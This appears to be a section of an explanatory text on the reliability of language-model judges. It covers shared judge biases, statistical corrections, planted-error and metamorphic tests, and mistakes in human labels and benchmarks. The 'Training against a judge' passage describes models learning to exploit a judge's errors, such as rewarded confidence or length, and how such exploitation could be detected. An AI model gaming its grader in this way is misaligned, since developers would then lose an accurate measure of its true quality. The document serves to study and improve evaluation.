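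If all the judges on a panel share a bias, their agreement does not reveal it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares three LLM judges' ratings of how 25 models behave with ratings from 151 people. The judges came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none rated models from its own developer. The judges' ratings of a model's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

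Contreras also had each model describe its own behaviour in a questionnaire. For responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, these descriptions correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's at only 0.18. Models may therefore share an idea of responsiveness that differs somewhat from people's. The evidence is weak, since this was one of five traits and the p-value was 0.04 with no correction for multiple tests. Still, three judges could agree perfectly and all have this bias, and only a comparison with people's ratings would reveal it.

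### Training against a judge

Rao and Callison-Burch note that developers also use rubric judges to provide rewards in training. The model writes many answers, a judge grades them, and training makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely. The model then learns whatever the judge rewards, including answers the judge grades highly by mistake.

In the table of shared errors above, the judge accepts 78 of every 100 candidate answers, of which 66 are right and 12 are wrong. Suppose the developer trains the candidate only on accepted answers, until it writes only answers the judge accepts, with the same mix of right and wrong as before among them. Its true accuracy rises from 70% to 66/78, or about 85%, while its accuracy as measured by the judge rises from 78% to 100%. The judge accepts all the remaining errors, about 15% of answers, so it can no longer be used to measure or correct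 them.

If the judge gives confident answers higher scores and confidence is easier to learn than medicine, further training could produce more wrong answers that the judge scores highly and reduce true accuracy. Training could also reward length. In Ansari and colleagues' data, doubling the length of an answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, even among answers from the same model. Training a model on those rankings would probably make its answers longer, whether or not physicians found them more useful.

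The *VerIF* experiment, described in the section on properties, measured a gap between a judge's verdicts and another oracle's. The model trained without code checks did about as well as the one trained with them on the benchmark graded mainly by a judge, but clearly worse on the benchmark graded by code. A developer who relied on the first benchmark would have seen no reason to keep the code checks. The gap doesn't prove that the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, because the two benchmarks test different instructions and the code checks gave direct practice on one of them. To detect exploitation, a developer would have to track the judge's score and an independent measure throughout training and look for the point at which only the judge's score keeps rising.

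### Whether model grading is always circular

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that the problem has a more basic cause than shared training data. Suppose an agent claims that a task is risky and sends the claim to a second language model, set up as a "risk expert". The expert agrees, and the agent's software records the reply the same way it records a sensor reading or a database row. The claim now counts as confirmed, although nobody has observed anything new. In their view, the system's design makes this circular, and a better expert wouldn't help because even an ideal model produces claims, not observations.

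They call the result a theorem, but it depends mainly on the assumption that the software treats every tool's output as an observation. They divide tools into those that observe the world, those that compute from observations, and those that generate text, and only the last kind causes the problem. The circularity disappears if the software labels generated text as such and does not count it as evidence. Their argument is therefore a sound warning against recording a model's opinion as fact, but it is less convincing as a claim that the opinion has no value.

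A verdict is evidence for a claim if the judge is more likely to accept the claim when it is true than when it is false. In the worked example, 70% of all the candidate's answers are right. Among those the judge accepts, 94% are right if the errors are independent and 85% if they are heavily shared, so the verdict is informative in both cases. It would be uninformative if the judge accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate. Telling these situations apart requires some answers whose correctness is known from a source other than the judge. Romanchuk and Bondar are right that the justification needs outside evidence at some point, though not for every answer.

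Another reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. A judge that could not have found the factors can still catch a wrong pair. Checking a timetable for clashes, or a quotation against a given document, can be easier in the same way.

Checking loses its advantage over answering when both require the same knowledge. A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty is no better at recognising the right one than at recalling it. Checking can even be harder, as it was for GPT-4 on some of the maths problems in the previous section. Showing GPT-4 its own earlier solution prevented most of its grading mistakes there. This is a difficulty for the strict form of Romanchuk and Bondar's argument, because the solution came from the same model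 and added no new observation.

References, tools and running code can supply information the judge lacks. A physician's reference answer lets a judge reject advice it would otherwise have accepted, and a calculator doesn't make the same arithmetic mistakes as a language model. If a judge runs a program and it crashes, the judge observes the crash directly.

Outside evidence reduces circularity only to the extent that its source is independent of what is being judged. A web search may return the same mistaken page from which the model learned a wrong date. Running a test shows accurately whether a program passes it, but if a model wrote the test after reading faulty code, it may have taken the expected result from that code, so that the test requires the fault, as some tests did in Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment.

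## Measuring and correcting a judge's errors

A developer can measure how often a model judge is wrong by having people grade some of the same answers. If the judge is too generous or too strict, the developer can correct the overall score it produces. Other tests need fewer human labels or none. The developer can put known errors into good answers and count how many the judge detects, or change answers in ways that should affect the verdict predictably and check whether it changes as expected.

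### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that a judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 wrongly rejects a tenth of the good answers, and one with a specificity of 0.8 wrongly passes a fifth of the bad ones.

Suppose a judge with these error rates passes 74% of a model's answers. This includes some bad answers and leaves out some good ones. If θ is the true share of good answers, then

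observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the estimated share of good answers is (0.74 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.54/0.70, or about 77%. If 77 of 100 answers are good, the judge passes about 69 of them and about 5 of the 23 bad ones, for a total of 74, which matches the 0.74 pass rate in the formula.

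Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that uncorrected scores are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. The judge in the example would score a model that is right 40% of the time at 48% and one that is right 90% of the time at 83%, so a 50-point gap would shrink to 35 points.

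The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the other figures. If the observed rate is off by one point, the corrected rate is off by 1.4 points when J is 0.7 and by 10 points when J is 0.1.

The developer also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels. With 100 good and 100 bad answers labelled, the corrected 77% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 points, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other answers. If the developer had ignored the judge and had people label 200 of the model's answers at random, the interval would have been slightly narrower, at about ±6 points.

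Lee and colleagues found that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can beat the same number of human labels used directly. At 90%, it does so only for models that are right between 17% and 83% of the time. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous replies, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

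### A judge that is easier on one model

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is good, not on which model wrote it. If so, a developer can measure these rates once and reuse them for every model, which saves a lot of labelling. The assumption is false when the judge shares more errors with one model than with another.

The previous section's worked example shows how large an error this can cause. The candidate was right 70% of the time in both versions. When its errors were independent of the judge's, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.88. When the two shared errors, the judge passed 78% of the answers. A developer who corrects that 78% with the sensitivity and specificity from the independent version gets (0.78 + 0.88 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.88 − 1), or 97%. That is 27 points too high, compared with 8 points for the uncorrected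 score.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro exam. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows two judges' estimates of this lead.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
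|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |

With shared error rates, the correction made the better model's apparent deficit roughly two to three times as large, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large as judge, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

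The developer could have predicted this from the difference in J. For Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma's were almost uninformative. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and comparing the results before sharing error rates, although this uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save. This check can still miss a problem, as it did on maths questions. There, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance and the two models were almost tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero.

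### Adding human labels to the judge's score

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels differently. The judge grades a large number of one model's answers, and people also grade a small random sample of that model's answers. The developer then adds the average difference between the people's verdicts and the judge's to the judge's overall score:

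estimate = judge's pass rate on the large set + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the sample.

Suppose the judge passes 74% of 10,000 answers. On a sample of 200, people pass 156 (78%) and the judge passes 150 (75%). The judge's pass rate is 3 points too low on the sample, so we add 3 points to 74% and estimate that people would pass 77% of all the answers.

The estimate is precise when the judge usually agrees with people, because the difference then varies little from sample to sample. If the judge often disagrees, using its verdicts can make the estimate less precise. A later version, PPI++, therefore weights the judge's verdicts by how closely they follow the people's. A useless judge gets a weight of zero, so the estimate is just the average of the human labels. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8.

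Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how many labels such methods can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, adding the judge is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of labels by

1/(1 − ρ²).

For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, ρ² is about 0.45 and the factor is 1.8, so its verdicts make 200 labels as useful as about 360. Although this judge agrees with people on 88% of answers, it reduces the number of labels needed by less than half.

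The paper's main result is that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it grades, then ρ² can't exceed ½ and the factor can't exceed 2. Such a judge saves at most half the labels, however many answers it grades.

To illustrate the limit, suppose a model gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and the judge gets 10 of its 100 verdicts wrong. At best, the judge rejects all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, so a person still has to check each rejection. The factor in this case is 1.8.

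The limit applies when verdicts are either right or wrong, people label a random sample, and the method for combining the verdicts is unbiased. It also depends on grading being about as hard as answering, and rises from 2 to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. Dorner and colleagues therefore expect judges to reduce human labelling more on tasks where checking is much easier than answering, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. A better method of choosing which answers to label can also help a little.

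In their experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, the factor exceeded 2 only when a leading model graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Having the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below 2 when the graded model was stronger than the judge. This limit matters most for new models, since a developer testing the best model available has no better one to use as the judge.

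Dorner and colleagues also show that a high agreement rate guarantees very little. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the ground truth 90% of the time but does not reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can still overestimate or underestimate a model's score by up to 15 points. In the worst case, a developer could trust its ranking of two models only if their scores differed by more than 30 points.

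Another approach is to remove a known bias, such as a preference for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helps only if people don't share the preference. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, people also tended to score longer summaries higher, and adjusting for length made it harder to pick out the best ones. The adjustment had the same effect on Nectar, a set of chatbot answers, but its ground truth was a ranking by GPT-4, which itself rewards detail. The Nectar result therefore shows only that the adjustment moved the judge away from GPT-4's preferences.

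### Planting errors

Mutation testing, which Liu and colleagues used to compare metamorphic relations with an oracle, measures how good a set of tests is. Software engineers plant one small fault in each of many copies of a program and count how many copies fail at least one test. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) points out that some changes don't affect what the program does, and that no procedure can identify them all. It also says the result is informative only if the planted faults resemble real ones.

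To test a judge in the same way, the developer takes an answer known to be good and introduces one error. An expert doesn't have to grade the altered answer, because the developer knows where the error is.

The developer also has to include answers without errors, since a judge that objects to everything will catch every planted error. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) found a version of this problem in judges that review diagrams of software concepts. A judge that lists many possible defects is more likely to mention the planted one, even if most of the others are imaginary. *EngTrace* (2025), which tests engineering reasoning, planted 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual errors in correct solutions. Each judge saw the altered step and, separately, the original, and got credit only if it objected to the altered step and not to the original.

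*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in records of an AI agent's work with patient data. It changed 60 records so that the agent used the wrong patient's number, and 18 so that the agent gave ten times too much or too little potassium or magnesium. It made harmless changes to another 60, such as adding a zero after a decimal. The agent's final answer stayed the same in half of the wrong-patient cases and all of the dosing cases, so a judge that read only the final answer could not have detected those errors.

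*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compared planted errors with real ones. It tested a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers that score too low on a set of checks. Ordinary code does some of the checks and a model judge does the others. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each.

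| Answers | Share withheld |
|---|---|
| Planted errors that code checks for | 100% |
| Planted errors that the judge checks for | 70–90% |
| The same correct answers, unchanged | About a third to two-fifths |
| Wrong answers that the model had actually given | 43.7% |

The first two rows are less reassuring than they look because the system also withheld many of the correct answers. If those correct answers are typical, it withheld real wrong answers only 4 to 10 percentage points more often than correct ones. That would make J at most 0.1, far too low for a useful correction.

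Real errors were probably harder to detect than planted ones because a model can make mistakes that nobody thought to check for, or that the judge would make too. The researchers had to think of each planted error, and the system had a check for every kind they planted. Planted errors are still useful for finding particular weaknesses. Of 58 answers in which the judge noticed a planted mistake, such as an average in place of a total, the system passed 11 anyway because the judge's objection was only one part of a weighted score. The developer can fix the scoring without improving the judge.

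A judge with low self-preference still needs a test like this. In *EngTrace*, leaving out the judge from a model's own family changed that model's score by at most 0.006. But with one model's responses excluded, each judge accepted between 90% and 97% of the incorrect steps it graded, and was almost equally lenient with all the models.

### Metamorphic tests of the judge

A developer can also test a judge without knowing whether any answer is good. The simplest such test, described earlier, is to swap the order of two replies. This test would be especially useful if judges that contradict themselves less were also right more often.

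Feng and colleagues checked this for their 13 judges on two benchmarks with labelled answers. The judges that contradicted themselves more when the replies were swapped also made more errors, with correlations of 0.80 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other. As with the forecasters, general ability probably explains part of this. The correlations are more useful for choosing a judge than for deciding which of its verdicts to trust.

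The right relation depends on what the judge is grading. Adding relevant detail to a summary should raise its score for coverage and lower its score for concision. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, therefore have a model read a judge's instructions and code, then propose tests for that judge. For a judge of toxicity, it took a neutral paragraph about an energy survey and added a remark that a residents' association functions at the level of a daycare room and should get its documents in large print with pictures. The remark contains no swear words, but the toxicity score should not fall:

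score with the remark ≥ score without it − ε,

where ε allows for random variation. The relation is loose, because a judge that doesn't notice the insult at all will give both versions the same score and pass.

Ludwick and Hsiao used their tests to rank 11 judges that assess whether summaries are faithful to their sources. The ranking closely matched one based on human labels (rank correlation 0.85). The correlation was only 0.10 for an earlier tool with a fixed set of tests, which suggests that designing tests for the particular judge is worth the effort.

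Automatically generated tests can themselves be wrong. Ludwick and Hsiao require each test to satisfy three conditions: the relation suits what the judge is meant to measure, the altered text contains the intended change, and the relation holds for that pair of texts. If each condition holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones hold, only 73% of the tests are valid. They had a panel of models check the conditions, but the check could miss mistakes that the panel and the test-writing model both make. The comparison with human labels is better evidence that the tests work.

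DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, screened five judges for a program that coaches dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared judges that run on local hardware with commercial ones, and tested for favouritism towards related models. The screening revealed that some coaching replies had been cut short, and that one commercial judge flagged invented facts that no other judge flagged. No dental hygiene expert had graded the replies, so the study could not show which judge was most accurate.

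DeShong and colleagues cite an earlier study of two small judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. In the extreme case, a judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 passes every test that requires equal results. Planting errors in the answers would expose it, because its scores would not fall. Judges that do respond to the answers can still rate them differently from people. In Contreras's study, the ratings of three model judges had an average correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings across five traits, and only 0.25 for deference.

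### Mistakes in the human labels

Sensitivity, specificity and prediction-powered inference all rely on people's verdicts as the ground truth. If those verdicts are wrong, the correction will reproduce their mistakes. Suppose a judge is perfect and 900 of 1,000 answers are good, but people mislabel 5% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. They mark 140 answers as bad, of which 95 are bad and 45 are good. The judge passes those 45, so its specificity appears to be only 68%. Correcting its accurate score of 90% with the sensitivity and specificity measured against people's verdicts gives 86%, the share that people passed.

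Hard material makes such mistakes more likely. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate-level students compare closely matched answers, and each comparison took more than ten minutes on average. The verdicts often contradicted each other. For each question, an average of at least 6.5 of the 30 verdicts would have had to change to be consistent with any ranking of the answers. Some of these contradictions are differences of taste rather than mistakes.

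People also change their grading criteria as they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners who used a tool for building automatic graders. They worked out some of their criteria only by grading outputs, and revised others as they saw more outputs, which the paper calls criteria drift. For example, a person grading summaries of medical notes might accept the first twenty without thinking about dosages, then see one that includes them and decide that every summary should. If the developer uses those first twenty labels to measure a judge that follows the new standard, the judge will seem too strict. The remedy is to grade a first batch, settle the criteria, and then grade that batch again.

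To reduce the cost of labelling, some developers have a model do part of it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 collections of code. Experts scored 15 of them, and a model that had been adjusted to match those experts scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that most of its agreement figures therefore measure how well a judge agrees with another model. All the models came from one family, so the judge and the labelling model may make the same errors.

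Published benchmarks have the same weakness, even when experts wrote the reference answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that professional developers had screened for fairness. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole set. The audit would have missed most tests that wrongly accept bad solutions, because those mostly belong to problems that models appear to solve, which the audit left out.

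The research organisation Epoch AI also had to correct FrontierMath, its set of very difficult maths problems. The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Where the reference answer was wrong, a correct solution would have failed, so the old scores partly reflected mistakes in the answer key.

### Evidence with a different source of error

A developer can compare two imperfect oracles that make different mistakes. This is more practical than looking for an oracle that never errs, which won't end this regress. Suppose people mislabel 5% of answers, a judge gets 10% wrong, and their errors are independent. The people and the judge will disagree on 14% of answers and both be wrong on only 0.5%. An expert who carefully re-examines the disagreements will find almost all the mistakes with about a seventh of the work of checking every answer.

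This fails if the errors have the same source. Suppose people start from the judge's verdicts and correct half of its mistakes. Their labels are still wrong 5% of the time, as before, but the judge has now made all the same mistakes. The expert would re-examine only the 5% of answers on which they disagree, and would miss every wrong label. People are easily influenced in this way, as some were by GPT-4's explanations in the 2023 study of model judges. DeShong and colleagues therefore plan to have their experts grade without seeing the judges' scores.

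The OpenAI audit followed the same approach as the expert in the first example. Problems where models' solutions often failed the tests were a good place to look for faulty tests. Repeated failures did not prove that the tests were wrong, since the problems could have been hard, so people had to read the problem, the solution and the test to determine the cause.

Some evidence, such as a crash, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. A proof checker can also verify a formal proof without being trained on mathematics from the web. Such evidence can still be wrong, for example if someone stated the theorem incorrectly, but a judge's preference for confident prose cannot cause that error.

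How much to check the labels depends on the decision. If two models differ by 15 points and independent checks suggest that the labels could be off by 2, more checking won't change which model the developer should choose. But if the models differ by 1 point, the same labels aren't accurate enough to show which is better, however many verdicts the judge provides.
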